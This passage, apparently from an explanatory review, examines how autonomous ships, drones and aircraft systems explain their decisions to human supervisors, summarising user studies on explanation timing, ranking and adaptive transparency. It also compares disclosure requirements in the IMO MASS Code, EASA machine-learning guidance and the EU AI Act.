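All four officers accepted the plan in both encounters with a single ship, and three accepted it in an encounter with two crossing ships. In the remaining encounter, with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four declined it. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. The fourth officer accepted the plan and found the comparison with the alternatives helpful in deciding.

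The three refusals do not mean that the explanations failed, because the officers could negotiate with other ships and the planner could not. An explanation that names the rule may even help an officer see that an agreement by radio could change the best choice. But no officer supervised the same encounters without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations affected any decision. Jose and colleagues also warn that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the idea.

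The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat that could manoeuvre quickly. One officer expected explanations to be more valuable on large ships, where a choice of manoeuvre has greater consequences because the ship responds slowly.

### Letting the supervisor ask

The officers disagreed about when the explanations should appear, and three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request. A supervisor could then go without them in an easy encounter and ask about a port turn in a hard one.

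Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe a similar arrangement for drones that help emergency crews search for people. When the supervisor asks about a decision, the drone should report what information it had at the time, what it decided and why. For example, if a drone starts following an object in a river, the supervisor can find out that it identified the object as a person. A supervisor who disagrees can watch that drone more closely or require it to get approval before it follows anyone.

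The best evidence on how people use such a choice comes from Tatasciore and colleagues. In one version of their experiments on choosing an uncrewed vehicle, participants selected how much information to see. They chose the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. This was a fairly weak test of the idea, because the fuller display did not improve accuracy even when participants always had it.

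Participants were no more likely to choose the fuller display when the stakes were higher. This is a problem if the system gives its reasons only when asked, because a situation can be dangerous without seeming difficult. If the system has missed a fishing boat, the supervisor may see an ordinary turn in open water and not think to ask about it.

Asking also takes time. Suppose that reading the reasons takes 20 seconds and requesting them takes 5. A supervisor who requests them in 40 percent of encounters spends an average of 10 seconds per encounter, rather than the 20 needed to read them every time. But each encounter that needs an explanation then takes 25 seconds, which leaves less time in the hardest encounters.

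Providing information on request therefore works better for details the supervisor can do without than for anything needed to avoid a collision. NASA's comparison of bands with the vector planner also suggested this.

Jose and colleagues suggest that a conversational system could let supervisors ask about possible manoeuvres in more depth. A spoken question might take less time than searching through menus, but the supervisor would still have to think of the right question and listen to the answer.

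### Several drones reporting at once

When several machines act at once, a supervisor may not know which one to ask about. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a system that addresses this by showing explanations automatically. The system showed up to four search drones on a map, next to live video from each. A drone could fly lower and slower in mist, follow a person it had found, return to base or plan a new route.

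In an early version, every such action opened a box with the reasons and technical details. The researchers showed recordings to 26 students who were familiar with drones, and 83 percent of them could not understand or check everything when several events happened at once. The researchers then put a short label beside each drone that named the event and the response. The larger box, which now included images from the drone's camera, appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

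The researchers tested the new design with 78 people recruited online, who each watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Each video lasted about 90 seconds. After a drone had explained its behaviour, the researchers stopped the video and asked the participants what was happening.

In two of the videos, one drone correctly found a person while another reported mist that was not there. Among the people recruited online, 64 percent understood both drones' actions when they saw only the short labels, compared with 48 percent when they saw the detailed boxes. If the 78 people were spread evenly over the videos, about 16 watched each one, so the difference is only two or three people. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

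Participants could correctly report four details on average about the drones' autonomous behaviour and surroundings, however many events there were. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. However, participants answered from memory, whereas a supervisor can look at the screen again. The result is a good reason to keep explanations short, but it does not establish that four is the right number for every display.

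If there is room for only a few explanations, the system has to rank them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang advise doing so by how uncertain an action is and how serious its consequences could be. They do not give a formula, but one simple method is to multiply the two:

priority = chance that the action is wrong × harm if it is wrong

Suppose one drone has slowed down for mist, with a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and an unnecessary slowdown would cause 2 points of harm. Another has stopped searching to follow a person, with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and following the wrong object would cause 50 points of harm. Multiplying the chance of error by the harm gives priorities of 0.6 and 5, so the system should first explain the second drone's decision, even though it is more likely to be correct. One of the experienced participants similarly thought that weather alerts could be a distraction.

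Agrawal and Cleland-Huang acknowledge that a supervisor who sees only the highest-ranked explanations may not know about some of the drones' actions. The ranking also fails when a system is confidently wrong. In the video with only short labels, the system treated the false report of mist as highly certain, so it did not open the box that would have helped people check the report. Only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the mistake.

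Explanations did not protect people from over-reliance either. When a single drone mistook an object for a person, five of the seven experienced participants accepted the sighting. People recruited online answered 23 percent of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a mission in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made over-reliance worse, but their data do not establish this because nobody watched the same mission without explanations.

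They suggest that, when a drone is unsure, the display should encourage the supervisor to look at the video and not just show a confidence score. Confidence labels brought no overall benefit in the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which gives this advice some support. But checking the video also takes attention. When there was one event, more than 80 percent of the participants recruited online looked at the video or wanted to. When there were two, only about 20 percent reported looking at both drones' videos.

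Supervisors of ships may need a ranking as well. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a proposal for one person to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water. Each ship would get about 10 minutes of attention an hour, so a ranking could determine whether the supervisor looks at a ship in time.

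### Estimating trust and workload from behaviour

A system can also base its disclosure on the supervisor's trust and workload. It might give more information to someone who is accepting its advice too readily, and less to someone who is overloaded. It cannot observe either directly, so it has to estimate them from what the person does.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that chooses what to disclose at each moment of a computer game. Players had to search 15 buildings as quickly as possible, and half of the buildings contained gunmen. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but a player who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Before each search, a robot inspected the building and recommended one type of armour. Its recommendations were right 70 percent of the time.

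The robot's report had three levels of transparency. The lowest gave the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected. The highest also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which players could examine for themselves.

Akash and colleagues chose between these levels with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices when the true situation is hidden. The table gives its four main parts.

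| Part of the model | In the game |
|---|---|
| States | The player's trust (low or high) and workload (low or high), which are hidden |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the level of transparency |
| Observations | Whether the player follows the recommendation, and how long the player takes to respond |
| Reward | A penalty for the time lost through the choice of armour and a penalty for slow responses |

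The system controls only the level of transparency, since the other two parts of the action depend on the building and on past events. After each response, the system updates its belief b about the player's state:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here s is the previous state, s′ the new state, a the action and o the observation. The sum predicts how the action changes the player, and the first term corrects that prediction using what the player did. The probabilities came from data on 196 people who had played with each level of transparency for a whole mission.

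For example, suppose the system predicts an 80 percent chance that the player's trust is high. In the fitted model, a high-trust player follows the recommendation 97.87 percent of the time, and a low-trust player rejects it 99.71 percent of the time. If the player rejects the recommendation, the estimated chance of high trust falls from 80 percent to about 8 percent. "Trust" in this model therefore means little more than whether the player has just agreed with the robot. The model would count a player as having low trust if they rejected one recommendation after studying the images, even if they still thought the robot was generally reliable.

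The system then chooses the level of transparency that it expects to bring the highest reward over the coming buildings:

R = ζ × R(decision) + (1 − ζ) × R(response time)

The designer sets ζ (zeta), a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much good decisions matter compared with fast ones. Choosing ζ is difficult in this game because checking the robot's report can save only a little time. If the robot reports no gunmen, there is a 30 percent chance that it is wrong. A building then takes 9 seconds on average with light armour and 7 with heavy armour, so a player who cannot check the report should always wear heavy armour. A player who could always tell where the gunmen were would need 5 seconds per building on average, saving only 2 seconds. But in the fitted model, the average response takes 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3 at high workload, so the extra thinking could cancel the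 saving.

This probably explains why the system never showed the thermal images when ζ was 0.5. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the player's trust was very likely to be high, to make the player check before agreeing.

Akash and colleagues tested these three settings with another 197 people. Among the fixed displays, the most transparent led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between the most and least transparent fixed displays on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, players made better decisions than with the middle fixed display, but responded more slowly.

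The experiment shows that a designer can adjust the balance between accuracy and speed by changing one number, but not that adaptation improves both at once. The researchers also did not compare the adaptive display with one that changed at random or followed a simple rule, such as showing the images whenever the robot recommends light armour. That rule would give players the images when a mistake could lose them 20 seconds, without any estimate of their trust.

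### When the display keeps changing

People learn where to look on a familiar display and notice when something is missing. This is harder if the display changes. If a ship's screen usually shows sensor warnings but hides them when the supervisor seems busy, an empty space could mean either that the sensors are working or that the system has hidden a fault.

The experiment by Akash and colleagues could not measure this drawback separately. The level of transparency sometimes changed rapidly from building to building, but the model's probabilities came from players who had seen one level throughout a mission. The researchers acknowledge that the changes themselves might affect trust and workload. A system that changes levels is also hard to test thoroughly, because three levels over 15 buildings allow more than 14 million sequences.

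Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, propose a way to make changes in what a system discloses less confusing. Their example is a driver with an automated navigator that keeps receiving new places to visit. When there are few places, the navigator gives the exact position of each. When there are too many, it gives only the position of the next one and shows where the rest are concentrated. The driver would practise with both kinds of description beforehand, and the navigator would announce each switch. Scali and Macredie had not yet tested the proposal.

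A supervisor could also predict the changes if they followed rules that the supervisor can inspect. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026) takes this approach to the related problem of when to hand support tasks over to automation. It specifies rules for the changes and an interface that shows the controller what has been delegated. A ship's display could similarly switch to short explanations whenever more than three ships are within 6 nautical miles. This rule would be cruder than estimating the supervisor's workload, but the supervisor could learn it.

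Estimates of workload can also lead a system to change its explanations in the wrong way. Akash and colleagues treat a slow response as a sign of high workload, but a supervisor may respond slowly because the system's reasons have revealed a problem. Shortening the explanation then would remove information when the supervisor was making the best use of it. In Van de Merwe and colleagues' study, navigators were slower but understood more when they could see the system's reasoning.

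In their review of 100 studies of autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues propose a system that would choose whether to display an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty, the alternatives or instructions for taking over. It would base this choice on the supervisor's response times, workload and past interventions, as well as the traffic, the visibility, the quality of communications and the system's confidence in its sensors. Using several signs should make the system less likely to misclassify careful reading as overload, but they report no test of the proposal.

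The goal the designer sets may be a bigger problem than the estimates. When the robot in the game recommended heavy armour, the system aimed to keep trust high, sometimes by showing less information. This did little harm in the game, because wearing heavy armour unnecessarily wasted only 4 seconds. On a ship, a system that showed less to keep the supervisor's agreement could hide evidence that its plan was wrong. A designer can avoid this by rewarding correct decisions rather than trust, as Akash and colleagues did, but the reward must also include a realistic penalty for rare disasters.

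One safeguard is to always show the most important information and vary only the detail. In the redesigned drone display, the short label appeared whether or not the larger box did, so the supervisor could always see that a drone had changed its behaviour. Similarly, a ship's display could always show the planned track, the detected objects and any sensor warnings, and vary only the reasons it gives.

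Zhang and colleagues also propose that the system record its outputs as evidence for validation and oversight. After an accident, investigators can work out from the design of a fixed display what the supervisor could have seen, but for an adaptive display they would need a record of what was on the screen at each moment.

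## What current rules require a system to disclose

Regulators have to approve ships, aircraft and cars, so their rules set the minimum a designer must show the supervisor. Some rules are exact, such as UN Regulation No. 157, which fixes the signal that tells a driver to take over and how many seconds the driver must then be given, and DO-365, which sets a minimum display for remote pilots. The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning and the European Union's AI Act mostly state goals. None of these three specifies a display, but they differ in how far the required information depends on the situation, the oversight level and the time to intervene.

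### A code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code covers cargo ships on which some functions run autonomously or under remote control, with or without a crew on board. It is voluntary for now, so its provisions describe what "should" happen.

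The code's definition of a "control action" follows the four-stage model, and its definition of "situational awareness" follows Endsley's three levels. A regulator could therefore check what the supervisor sees of each of the four stages, although the code does not set out such a check.

Under its main provision on oversight, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and take control. This is the inequality between response time and time to intervene, stated without numbers. More detailed provisions follow for particular tasks.

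| Matter | What the code calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information for navigation | The system continuously monitors and analyses everything needed for safe navigation, and makes the information and analysis accessible "as necessary" | What is necessary, and whether it is always on the screen |
| Collision avoidance | Timely action that follows the COLREGs and rests on an assessment of the risk | Whether and when the supervisor sees the planned manoeuvre |
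| Alerts | Preferably one alert for each situation, with enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response | How many seconds or minutes of warning to give |
| Override | Controls that are simple, work immediately and do not depend on the system they override | How a supervisor would know that an override is needed |
| Remote operations centre | Sufficient and accurate data, the status of the connection, and a clear indication of which systems the operator can control | How many ships one operator may supervise |
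| Change of master or watch | Enough time for the new person to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship | How long this takes |

The gap in the second row is surprising, because van de Merwe and colleagues treat the planned manoeuvre as the minimum a supervisor needs. The general provision on verifying decisions partly fills the gap, since nobody can verify a decision they cannot see, but it does not specify when the decision must appear. A regulator could reject a display that reveals the plan only as the ship begins to turn, but would have to argue that it does not give "ample time".

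The rule for changes to the voyage plan is clearer. The navigation system should not be able to use or modify the plan until the master has approved it, and it should alert the master if conditions require the ship to depart from it. The planned route has limits on how far the ship may deviate, so a small avoiding turn within those limits presumably needs no approval, while a detour that changes the planned route does. The master would then approve some of the system's actions and only supervise others, sometimes within the same encounter.

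### Alerts and handovers at sea

The provisions on alerts come closest to specifying the order in which information should appear. Each alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. An audible alert should also lead the operator to the right workstation, which shows at least the cause on request. This order suits an operator with little time, who can learn the consequences before looking into the cause.

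IMO also wants the system to warn the operator when a critical system "is about to exceed" the conditions it was designed for, as well as when it has done so. An early alert could satisfy Rødseth and colleagues' condition if the system recognises the problem and leaves more time than the slowest operator needs.

The code's rules on handovers mainly aim to avoid confusion about who is in charge. Only one master can be responsible for a ship at a time, and two places must not control it at once. Both the ship and the remote operations centre should show where the ship is being controlled from. These rules prevent conflicting orders from two sources, as happened at Überlingen.

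A sudden takeover from a machine is harder than a planned handover between two people, because a supervisor whose ship is turning the wrong way can't wait until they know the situation, as an incoming master can. Under the code, operators should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The automation conundrum makes this standard hard to meet, especially for someone who has watched for hours without intervening. The code also calls for training, emergency drills and watch duties designed to keep people attentive, which may help but cannot guarantee that a person will be ready at any moment.

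### What changes with the situation

Under the code, the ship's records should set out how people supervise each function in each phase of the voyage. They should also state the conditions in which each way of operating is safe, including limits on visibility, wind or traffic, such as the code's example of a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. The situation therefore affects where and how the ship may operate autonomously, but the code has no provision for changing the display when traffic gets heavier.

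The safer use of such limits may be to keep an autonomous mode out of crowded water. In van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment, complex traffic lowered navigators' situation awareness whichever display they had. Restricting the mode avoids this problem, while a better display only reduces it. The disadvantage is that the crew or the remote operator must take over just when the traffic becomes difficult, unless the ship changes mode well in advance.

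Regulators can also examine the number of ships. In an example from IMO, a centre's operators have approval to control one ship, and if the company adds a second, the regulator may have to review the assumptions behind that approval. Applicants must also submit a summary of how tasks are divided between people and machines, with enough detail for the regulator to evaluate the operators' expected workload. A company planning to put one person in charge of three ships would have to address the kind of decline in performance that Veitch and colleagues found.

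The code has separate provisions on transparency and explainability, but they are of limited use to an operator watching a screen. The transparency provision is a single sentence calling for transparency in the design of systems and decision-making. The explainability provision calls for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, and refers to auditable methods, data sources and design documents, which are better suited to an inspector who has weeks to study them. The provision on controllability is more useful to the operator because it calls for "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" and prompt indicators of what the system is doing.

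The code has firmer provisions for investigators. The ship's systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions. The code does not specifically mention recording what was on the supervisor's screen.

### When the code becomes binding

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on the mandatory version is planned for 2028, and that version is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Earlier expected dates have slipped.

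*Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported in May 2022 that the mandatory code was planned to enter into force on 1 January 2028. By June 2024, the committee had moved this date to 2032, according to BIMCO's *IMO MSC 108 highlights* (2024). It still hoped to adopt the voluntary code in May 2025, but did so in May 2026. The day before the May 2026 session closed, an IMO announcement (2026) described the voluntary period as "at least two years". That could suggest that binding rules will apply from 2028, but work on them is only due to start that year.

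The committee is next due to meet from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), which does not list the code among the amendments up for adoption. At that session, the committee is due to re-establish a working group to develop a framework for collecting experience with the voluntary code.

### Aviation guidance that depends on time

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, deals with explanations more directly. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sorts systems into levels by how they share work with people. The table applies these levels to an invented cockpit system that helps pilots choose another airport when they cannot continue to their destination.

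| Level | Relationship | The diversion system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports human perception and analysis | Shows the weather and runways at nearby airports |
| 1B | Supports human decisions | Recommends one airport |
| 2A | Cooperates with the human | Flies the diversion that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with the human | Chooses and flies a diversion under supervision, and revises it with the crew |
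| 3 | Advanced automation | Diverts by itself, with a person only as a safeguard or with no supervision |

EASA calls level 2 human–AI teaming and divides it into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal by doing tasks agreed in advance. In collaboration, the pilot and the system work toward a shared goal and can change their plan as they go, so the pilot needs to see how the system has assessed the situation, and the system needs information about the pilot's assessment. Collaboration therefore needs more explanation than cooperation, even if the screen shows the same route.

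The guidance separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for users. For users, the applicant must first identify which outputs need explaining. The applicant then sets the level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much users generally trust the system. The timing must account for how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and the effect on operations. Users should also be able to ask for an explanation or more detail.

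Suppose the diversion system works at level 1B. An airliner is cruising at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, when a passenger falls seriously ill. The best place to leave the route is 40 nautical miles ahead, so the pilots have 5 minutes to decide. The system recommends an airport and gives its main reason, such as a hospital close to the runway. A pilot who had another airport in mind can ask for a comparison of the weather, landing distance and flying time.

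If there is smoke in the cabin instead, the pilots need to turn at once. The system could show only the airport, the heading and the minutes to landing, then show the comparison after the aircraft has turned. Both displays could meet EASA's objectives, even though one discloses much less at first. The applicant would have to justify the difference by how urgent the situation is.

The experiments support some of these objectives better than others. Van de Merwe and colleagues' navigators needed more time when they saw the system's reasons, which is a good argument for considering urgency. The evidence for explanations on request is weaker, because Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. EASA also wants the explanation to indicate how reliable an output is, although the experiments with confidence labels and percentages were discouraging. An applicant could follow the guidance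 and still produce an explanation that doesn't improve decisions, so the regulator should ask for tests with pilots.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a rule proposal that builds on the guidance. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and ways for applicants to comply.

### The AI Act and the human overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI in many sectors. Articles 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in areas such as employment and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

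Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation or person using it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. Most of this is general knowledge that a supervisor can learn before starting work. It does not cover what the system is doing at a given moment.

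Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, this person must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

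Article 14 requires these measures to match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. Its requirements therefore vary with the level of oversight and, more loosely, with the situation. But it sets no minimum time to intervene, even in general terms like the IMO's "ample time".

The Tempe crash shows how much this omission could matter. Uber's operator could stop the system at any moment, but the first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A court could reasonably decide that this does not allow effective oversight, but the article specifies no warning time to compare with the 0.2 seconds.

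The Act leaves marine equipment, aviation and road vehicles largely to the laws of those sectors, so it would not have applied directly to a car like Uber's even in Europe. When the European Commission makes new rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. The Act will therefore affect pilots and drivers in Europe mostly through aviation and vehicle rules.

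The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the systems that the Act covers directly. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Stating a goal or fixing a display

A regulator can check a fixed requirement with simple tests. To check a car's request to take over, an inspector can look for the picture of hands and a steering wheel and time how long the car waits before it begins to stop. Two inspectors should reach the same result. Passing the test shows that the car displays the signal and waits the required time, but not that a driver who has been watching a film understands the traffic 10 seconds later.

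A goal such as "ample time and sufficient information" addresses what matters, but someone has to turn it into a test. Suppose a ship can keep itself safe for 120 seconds after an alert, and two companies test their displays with the same operators. With the first display, operators take 40 seconds on average to understand the situation and take control, and the slowest takes 70. With the second, the average is 30 seconds but the slowest operator takes 130. Only the first display meets Rødseth and colleagues' condition. A regulator who tested only the average would also approve the second, even though its slowest operator takes control 10 seconds too late.

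The IMO gives regulators some basis for such a test. Applicants must agree the evaluation criteria with the regulator and plan how to verify the ship's functions, and remote operators should take part in the validation. Overall, the ship is held to the safety expected of a conventional ship. That standard is hard to apply to a display, because a conventional ship has no autonomous navigator whose plans the officer must judge.

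Rules that set goals suit the variety of shipping. A small ferry in a harbour and a large cargo ship in mid-ocean leave their supervisors very different amounts of time to intervene, so a display designed for one could be poor for the other. Requiring a fixed display can also preserve a mistake. The misleading TCAS order to "adjust" vertical speed, for example, was standard until a new version replaced it. Under a goal, an operator who finds a clearer way to show a planned turn can use it without waiting for an international committee to change the rule.

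On the other hand, a fixed minimum protects supervisors from poor displays that a company might otherwise persuade a regulator to approve. It also helps people who move between ships, since a symbol that means "give way" on one screen should not mean something else on the next. A fixed minimum is also easier for regulators to apply. Judging whether an explanation suits the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation takes specialists in human factors, and some national authorities may have few or none. Without a fixed minimum, different authorities could approve very different displays under the same code.

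A good fixed requirement starts from a goal, so the two approaches overlap. RTCA's committee made bands the minimum display for remote pilots only after NASA had tested which displays helped them stay well clear of other aircraft. This was possible because the task was narrow and the researchers had repeatedly measured how pilots performed it. Ship supervision varies more, and the main experiment with navigators did not measure how many wrong plans they stopped.

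The IMO's code could include a minimum of this kind. Its chapters on specific functions list "expected performances" under each goal, and some are already quite specific, such as override controls that work immediately. The mandatory version could add one to the collision-avoidance provisions that requires the system to show a planned manoeuvre before it begins and early enough for the supervisor to stop it. Companies could provide the evidence for this requirement if, during the years of voluntary use, they record how long supervisors take to respond and which wrong manoeuvres they miss.
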